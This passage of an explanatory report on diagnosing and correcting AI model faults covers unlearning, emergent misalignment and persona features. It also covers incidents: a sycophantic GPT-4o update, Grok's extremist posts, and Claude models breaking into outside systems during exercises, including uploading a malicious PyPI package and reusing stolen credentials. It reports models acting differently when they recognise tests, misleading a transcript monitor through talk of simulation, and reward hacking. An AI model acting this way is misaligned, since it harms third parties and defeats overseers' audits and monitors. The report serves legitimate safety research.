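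The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the English-only model. A third model, which had started from random weights and learned to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The models had behaved almost identically before the Korean training, so the difference must have come from what their weights still contained.

This suggests a remedy based on distillation, which means training one model, the student, to reproduce another's output probabilities. If a developer makes a model unlearn a subject and then distils it into a student that starts with random weights, the student copies the behaviour without inheriting the old weights. In the example with a hundred facts, the student is trained only on zeros for those facts, so nothing in its training would make it store them. Lee and colleagues found that this made removal last much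 longer with three unlearning methods, although the student was only as good as the model it copied. In an arithmetic test, RMU had already damaged the addition and subtraction that the model was supposed to keep, and distillation helped less.

Distilling into an empty network costs about as much as training one. A cheaper version starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_student = (1 − α)·θ_unlearned + α·β·N

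N is random noise, β sets its size, and α controls how much of the old network the damage wipes out. A larger α makes the removal last longer but requires more training to repair the damage. At its strongest setting, the method matched the durability of perfect filtering with 60% to 80% of the computation and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

Those figures come from small models on artificial tasks. On Gemma 2, a released model with 2 billion weights, the removal of hazardous knowledge also lasted longer, but general knowledge fell by almost 5 points, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. A developer with the full data could probably do better, but would need more computation.

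### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

The shared weaknesses of filters and unlearning have led researchers to change the training recipe. A document filter must keep or remove a whole page, even if only two sentences are about medicine. Rathi and Radford instead excluded individual tokens from the training objective. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about a 30th. They also found that the token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did, despite the worry that models lacking medical knowledge won't recognise the questions they should refuse.

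Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to a document filter. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the medical documents they had removed:

θ ← θ + c·η·∇ℓ(medical text)

This is an ordinary training step with its sign reversed, and c sets its strength. The table compares models with about a billion weights. The first two columns of figures show how much higher the loss on correct answers was than in an unfiltered model. The last column shows how much medical text each model needed in fine-tuning to predict medical articles as well as the unfiltered model did.

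| Method | Medical questions | Biology questions | Tokens to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filter | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filter | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filter, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Document filter with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

Before fine-tuning, RMU had removed the most medical knowledge. A developer who tested only at that point would have picked it, although it was nearly as easy to reverse as the document filter alone. Suppression lasted about fourteen times as long as RMU and did less damage to knowledge of biology.

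The token counts are far below the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical articles partly by adapting to their style, which probably takes much less text than learning their content. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning to roughly 16 million tokens and tested the models on medical questions, the token-filtered model did as well as the document-filtered one, while the suppressed model still did worse. So the twentyfold advantage over document filtering depends partly on the measure.

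All these methods require the developer to choose the subject before pretraining, as gradient routing does too.

### How a narrow lesson spreads

Emergent misalignment starts much later, in fine-tuning. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, whereas the original model gave none. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50% after fine-tuning. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, the fine-tuned GPT-4o suggested hiring a hitman.

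Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the intent the examples imply. An assistant seems malicious if it slips a security hole into a trusting user's program, but not if the user asked for one. But Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained on the classroom version did misbehave when a question mentioned educational purposes.

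### Finding and steering the feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause in GPT-4o's activations. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and ran the same 44 prompts through the model before and after bad fine-tuning. They ranked the features by how much their activation increased, steered the model with the top thousand, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

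The strongest feature was active on quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comic-book villain. Subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour, whether they had learned it from insecure code or from bad advice on other subjects. This is strong evidence that the feature affects the behaviour, and a much better result for sparse autoencoders than their AxBench scores would suggest. Steering could also make answers incoherent, so the researchers used the strongest setting that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%.

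They also had an easier task than most developers would, because they already knew what the fault was, had prompts that brought it out, and could compare the model with a copy without the fault from just before a short fine-tuning run.

The result holds beyond GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found single features in four open-weight models that could raise misalignment to as much as 62% or return a misaligned model almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports extracting the relevant directions before any bad fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore seems to strengthen a character the model had already learned in pretraining.

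### Repairing the model with good examples

Wang and colleagues also repaired a misaligned GPT-4o by further training. About 120 examples of secure code cut its misalignment score to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%, even though the training that caused the misalignment had been about code. Health advice removed most of the misalignment outside coding, but by the end of a longer repair, the model trained on it still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code.

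Such repairs may not be as fast as they seem. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, alternately misaligned and repaired a model using risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to repair the model, which then resisted a second round of risky ones. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again.

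Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, found that the content of the examples matters even when the amount of text is the same. A short round of training on corrected medical answers lowered the misalignment rate by 12.5 points more than training on ordinary chat did. Correct answers to different medical questions worked just as well, so a developer may not need to know which examples caused the misalignment to make this kind of repair.

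In the main experiment, Epifano fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on a training set that was half bad medical advice and half harmless chat. Before fine-tuning, Epifano edited the data itself, either deleting some of the bad answers or having another language model correct them. The table shows the resulting misalignment rates, averaged over three random seeds.

| Share of bad answers changed | Deleted | Rewritten |
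|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting half the bad answers hardly helped, and Paulo and colleagues saw a similar result when they deleted bad career advice. Rewriting them cut misalignment by half and made the model better at medicine. Misalignment did not fall when the rewrites kept the bad advice and changed only the wording, which suggests that the correct content was what reduced it.

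Deleting every bad answer from the training data would remove the source of the problem, but Epifano tried to build a tool to find such answers and it failed its test. Deleting only enough of them to pass the usual checks isn't safe. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

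### Why the two faults respond differently

Deleting text worked well for hazardous knowledge and badly for emergent misalignment. The reverse was true of replacing text. O'Brien and colleagues added rewritten biology papers full of false information to the training data, expecting this to strengthen the filter. The papers gave no convincing benefit and often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology.

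They suggest that the difference is between knowledge and propensities, meaning tendencies to behave in some way. A precise scientific fact comes from few documents, and a model that never sees them can't easily work it out. A tendency such as malice doesn't depend on precise facts, and examples of it are everywhere in fiction, history and news. This explanation is speculative, but it fits both sets of results and the experiments of Tice and colleagues, in which adding stories about well-behaved AI helped more than filtering out discussion of AI.

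The network with a hundred facts helps explain the rest. Let wᵢ now be what a villain would do in situation i, which the model learned in pretraining, and let g be how strongly the model plays the villain. Training on bad medical advice raises g, so the model misbehaves in every situation. Training on good advice about almost any subject lowers g, which is why the repair can be quick. But it leaves every wᵢ in place, so later training can bring the whole character back. The same structure makes unlearning fragile and emergent misalignment easy to repair. The fishing trip shows that this account is too simple, because a real model can have a separate g for each context.

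By this standard, filtering comes closest to removing the cause of hazardous knowledge, and distillation after unlearning can approach the same result. RMU mainly suppresses the expression of that knowledge. For emergent misalignment, steering and good examples both suppress the behavior, though good examples in the original subject also undo some of what the bad fine-tuning taught. The most thorough remedy is to return to the weights saved before the bad fine-tuning and repeat the fine-tuning with corrected data. Even that doesn't remove the villainous character learned in pretraining. Persona vectors and concept ablation fine-tuning are meant to keep new training from strengthening such a character.

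### The levels side by side

None of these studies removed hazardous knowledge by steering alone, so the last column covers only emergent misalignment. RMU and circuit breaking target activations but do so by changing the weights, so the table lists them under weights.

| | Data and recipe | Weights | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility | People can recognise hazardous papers and bad advice, but not foresee that deleting half the bad advice will barely help | Low: a model's answers don't reveal whether knowledge is gone or hidden | Fairly high: the main feature has a recognisable meaning and steers as expected |
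| Reach | Filtering covers stored knowledge but not passages in the prompt; rewriting half the bad answers halves misalignment | Unlearning brings test scores near chance; good examples help across subjects, but cues from the bad data can revive the fault | One feature works on models misaligned by different subjects |
| Locality | Filtering costs little general ability; rewriting improves medical answers | RMU harms neighbouring subjects | Up to 10% of answers may be incoherent at the chosen strength |
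| Durability | Filtering resists about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning; no comparable test of rewriting | Unlearning is easy to reverse unless distillation follows; bad examples can misalign a repaired model again | Lasts only while somebody applies the steering |
| Cost | Under 1% extra for filtering, plus a full pretraining run if the model already exists; rewriting needs a new fine-tuning run | A short training run, or 60% to 80% of a full one with distillation | A sparse autoencoder and a search for the feature, then a small addition at every use |

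## What developers do in practice, and how they check a correction

A company whose released model is misbehaving has hours or days to respond, while researchers can spend months comparing remedies for a fault in a test model. The company therefore usually starts with whatever it can change fastest, and turns to the training recipe later.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), late that Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous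 version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The new prompt quickly relieved much of the problem but left the sycophantic weights in use. Restoring the old weights is like reverting a bad software release. It doesn't require an explanation of what went wrong, and the old version's behaviour was already familiar. But it also meant losing whatever the update had improved, such as its handling of memory and its fresher data.

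OpenAI found the fault through user feedback and its own monitoring of early use, and used its knowledge of the training recipe to explain it. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

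Some invented numbers show how harmless steps can add up to a sudden change. Suppose the total reward is

R = w · quality + (1 − w) · approval

and a plain reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on quality, w | Plain reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If w is lowered from 1 to 0.7, the plain reply still gets a higher reward than flattery. If w is lowered slightly further, flattery gets the higher reward, and RL then trains the model towards it.

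OpenAI's usual checks missed this. The model did well in offline tests and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model anyway. The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting the fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had probably helped cause it.

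OpenAI then promised to change its training techniques, test for sycophancy before each launch, and allow bad behaviour to block a launch even when the A/B results are good. The longer post gives no sycophancy score for either version of the model. The evidence for the rollback was people's experience with the old version, but evidence for the new training recipe would have to come from tests that OpenAI was only then adding.

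### xAI's changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* that in early July 2025 xAI instructed Grok, in its system prompt, to assume that media viewpoints are biased. Shortly afterwards, Grok began to post extremist statements.

According to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update late on 7 July added obsolete instructions to Grok's input. They stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the chatbot. The Decoder reports that the instructions required Grok to mirror the tone of the posts it was answering and not to avoid politically incorrect statements. xAI deleted the old code, restructured the system around it and published the new prompt.

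This fault was in ordinary source code. The unwanted text was in the program that assembles the prompt, so deleting it was a repair that people could read and understand. Anyone who runs the model can also easily test such a diagnosis by comparing its answers to the same posts with and without the suspect lines.

But a week later xAI had to change the prompt again. When someone asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When someone asked for its opinion, it reasoned that it was xAI's model and searched for what the company or Musk had said. The most relevant new line, according to Willison (2025), begins "Responses must stem from your independent analysis". The surname problem shows that removing a cause doesn't remove its existing effects, because text from the earlier episode was still on the web. And with the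 new line, xAI only instructs Grok not to defer to its maker. Whatever inclines it to defer is still in the weights, and the behavior could return under a different prompt.

### Claude's break-ins

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, where a model must obtain secret data from a practice network. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error left it available. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

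Several of the company's responses changed neither the data nor the weights. Such measures limit the damage a model can do, but they don't make it less likely to attempt harmful actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed milder cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The company then switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had checked its safeguards, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary (2026).

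To find out why the models had acted this way, Anthropic first read their chains of thought. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and in July the company largely accepted this. It later withdrew that judgement after a resampling experiment, in which researchers returned to a point in the transcript, changed the evidence the model saw and let it continue. Clearer signs that the network was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned with a bias towards finishing its task.

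Claude Opus 4.7 had a different fault. It identified its target as a real company but treated the exercise as permission to attack. It attacked far less often when researchers added clues that an attack was unauthorised. Training a model to check for permission might correct Opus 4.7 but do little for Mythos 5, even though the damage looked similar.

Readings of the activations contributed less. They suggested only weakly that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

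### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic then searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Mild forms appeared in 1.7% to 3.4% of RL episodes, but they did not become more common as training went on, so training was probably not consistently reinforcing them. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was simulated. The websites were in fact simulated, and flaws in some of the tasks made the intended solution impossible. A model with many such experiences may come to assume it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure.

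A decision about the recipe was a better lead. Anthropic had built a few training tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and it rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it, and now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. The two versions also differed in another reward, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the tasks.

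In a later, cleaner experiment, researchers took a copy of the model from midway through RL that scored an average of 5.2 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. Continuing its training with a broader set of such tasks lowered the score to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, trained from the same copy, scored 4.1. This is good evidence that the training recipe affects the fault, though with only one run of each kind, chance may explain some of the difference.

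Anthropic also has evidence about a suspected cause of a related fault. It had previously trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to hack rewards, meaning to get high scores by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. In a simplified simulation of another company's security incident, this variant attacked an outside service in 38% of runs, while none of the eight released models tested did so. Introducing a suspected cause to see whether the fault appears is ordinary debugging practice, and it works even when nobody can read the weights.

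### Who can make which change

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each hold the data, the weights and the servers, so they could act at every level, whereas other people have fewer options.

| | Data and recipe | Weights | Activations | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Any change, for the next training run | Any change, including a return to an older copy | Steering | Yes |
| Someone with downloaded weights | Only the data for further training | Fine-tuning, editing, unlearning | Steering | Yes |
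| Customer of a hosted model | No | Only if the vendor sells fine-tuning | No | Yes, below the vendor's own instructions |

Customers can still write detailed instructions and withhold tools and passwords that the model doesn't need. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic thinks some of its October cases might not have happened if the task had specified the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. But the company also points out that people give models ambiguous tasks every day, so the model has to cope without careful instructions.

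Hosting a model makes corrections easier to distribute. OpenAI's rollback reached every ChatGPT user within days because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers. A developer that has published a model's weights can release a better version but can't make anyone install it, and anyone who has the weights can undo a correction with further training. On the other hand, a company that runs its own copy won't have its assistant's personality changed unexpectedly by an update.

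The same differences in access affect who can check a correction. A customer can only test the model's outputs. Someone with the weights can also read activations and compare the model with the one it came from. Only the developer can search the original training data or retrain from a copy saved partway through training.

### How much a clean test proves

Developers usually check a correction with a held-out audit, a set of situations that played no part in making the correction. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access deliberately left on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the exercise's scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

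Suppose a corrected model went through 43 such runs without a bad one. If its true rate of misbehaviour is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 43 runs, this is 6.7%. The correction would clearly have helped, but the fault could still occur in one run in fifteen. It would take about 3,000 clean runs to show that the fault occurs in fewer than one run in a thousand. Each of the runs behind Anthropic's four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

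An audit also covers only the situations somebody thought to test. Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training, and the assessment revealed several problems, including the blackmail that Kutasov and colleagues later worked on. But the audits before Mythos 5's release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the break-ins. Nobody had tested the model on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and contained some signs that it was simulated and others that it was real.

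Where good tests already exist, correction can be quick. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised further training for ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. Each attempt trained the target model for about half an hour on one chip. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. OpenAI's problem in April 2025 was well characterised in this sense, and a sycophancy test before launch might have caught it. The break-ins were not well characterised, because nobody had a benchmark for that behaviour until after they happened.

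### Comparing models before and after

Another check is to give the old and new models the same situation and compare what they do. Anthropic replayed its incident transcripts up to the moment before a harmful action, then let different models take the next turn. The table shows how often each model avoided the harmful action.

| Transcript | Model from the incident | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
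|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | about 23% | 100% | about 85% |
| Internal research model | near 0% | near 0% | about 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | about 17% | just under 50% | about 82% |

The middle row shows that Opus 5 still had the fault, which a test on only the Mythos 5 transcript would have missed. A weakness of the method is that the newer model has to continue from another model's decisions, and might never have reached that point itself. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also differ from Mythos 5 in many ways, so the table can't show which change in training helped.

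A comparison can also cover the models' internals. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared fine-tuned open-weight models with their base versions neuron by neuron, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the fine-tuning had introduced. They also examined models after other researchers had used various methods to make them unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

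### When the model recognises the test

A held-out audit assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. Let p be the rate of misbehaviour when the model takes a situation to be real, q the rate when it recognises a test, and r the share of tests that it recognises. The audit then measures

(1 − r)·p + r·q

Suppose a model misbehaves in 8% of the situations it thinks are real and never in tests it recognises. If it recognises nine tests in ten, auditors will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.8%. Running more of the same tests will make that estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to 8%.

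This has happened with a released model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour, partly because it recognised the tests. When researchers used steering to suppress that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Steering may be better suited to checking a model in this way than to correcting one, because a check has to work only during the test and it matters less that the effect is temporary. Side effects still matter. The steering vector could disturb the model in other ways and cause some of the misbehaviour, so 8% is only a rough estimate.

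A model's chain of thought doesn't reliably show whether the model has recognised a test. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoders in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

Recognizing a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic recreated the break-ins in a simulation, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. If they would behave better in a real one, their figures are too high. Anthropic takes little comfort from this, because Mythos 5 had also called the real internet a simulation.

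A model's stated reasons can also mislead the monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors is a language model that reads transcripts afterwards and flags dangerous actions. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the break-in, because the talk of a simulation led it to conclude that the actions had no real consequences. It flagged about 50% when the chain of thought was removed. But hiding the reasoning from the monitor doesn't solve the problem. In the transcript of the internal research model, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had written about it.

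### Whether anyone can read a model well enough to repair it

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers grow AI systems instead of crafting them. Engineers understand the training procedure but not the numbers it produces, so when a model does something nobody intended, they can't find the responsible part and fix it. The recent cases largely fit this. OpenAI swapped one set of weights for another, xAI edited a prompt, and Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training without finding a root cause.

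The argument's use of the word "repair" is open to challenge. Doctors treated many diseases before they understood them, and Anthropic's extra training tasks measurably reduced a fault that nobody had located in the weights. But Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with systems much more capable than people, and they expect no second attempt after such a system fails seriously. A correction that leaves severe harm in a third of simulated runs doesn't resolve that concern.

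Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, started from nearly the same description in the 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, but drew a more hopeful conclusion. Amodei compared the goal to a medical scan. Developers would scan a model, train it to fix the problem, and scan it again to see whether the training had worked. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems this way by 2027. Developers would use the scan to diagnose problems and check corrections, but would still make the corrections through the training recipe. Anthropic's work on the break-ins roughly followed this pattern, except that the scan was the weakest part of the evidence. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, also complains that interpretability rarely connects understanding to action, and proposes a system in which, for example, a doctor could question a model, receive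 an explanation in medical terms and order a specific correction.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had lowered its ambitions by then. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda said that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead, because there was no clear path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. In December 2025 Nanda and colleagues announced that the team had moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. They now judge progress by results on measurable stand-in tasks. The test-recognition case is a good argument for this approach, since a simple steering vector exposed a flaw in an important audit without requiring anyone to understand the whole network. But a tool can do well on a stand-in task without improving anyone's understanding, which a developer may need when a fault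 is unlike any previous one.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts, but now prioritises finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and catching misalignment that a model doesn't put into words. This is partly because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

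Lindsey also wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But training sometimes generalizes further. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 1.7 and 1.6 for biased reasoning, far below Mythos 5, although Anthropic had not been tracking that fault closely when it trained them. The test didn't exist yet, so the improvement must have spread from changes made for other reasons. Developers can't yet predict which training will spread like this and which will affect only the cases it covers, and Lindsey's team has made that one of its research questions.
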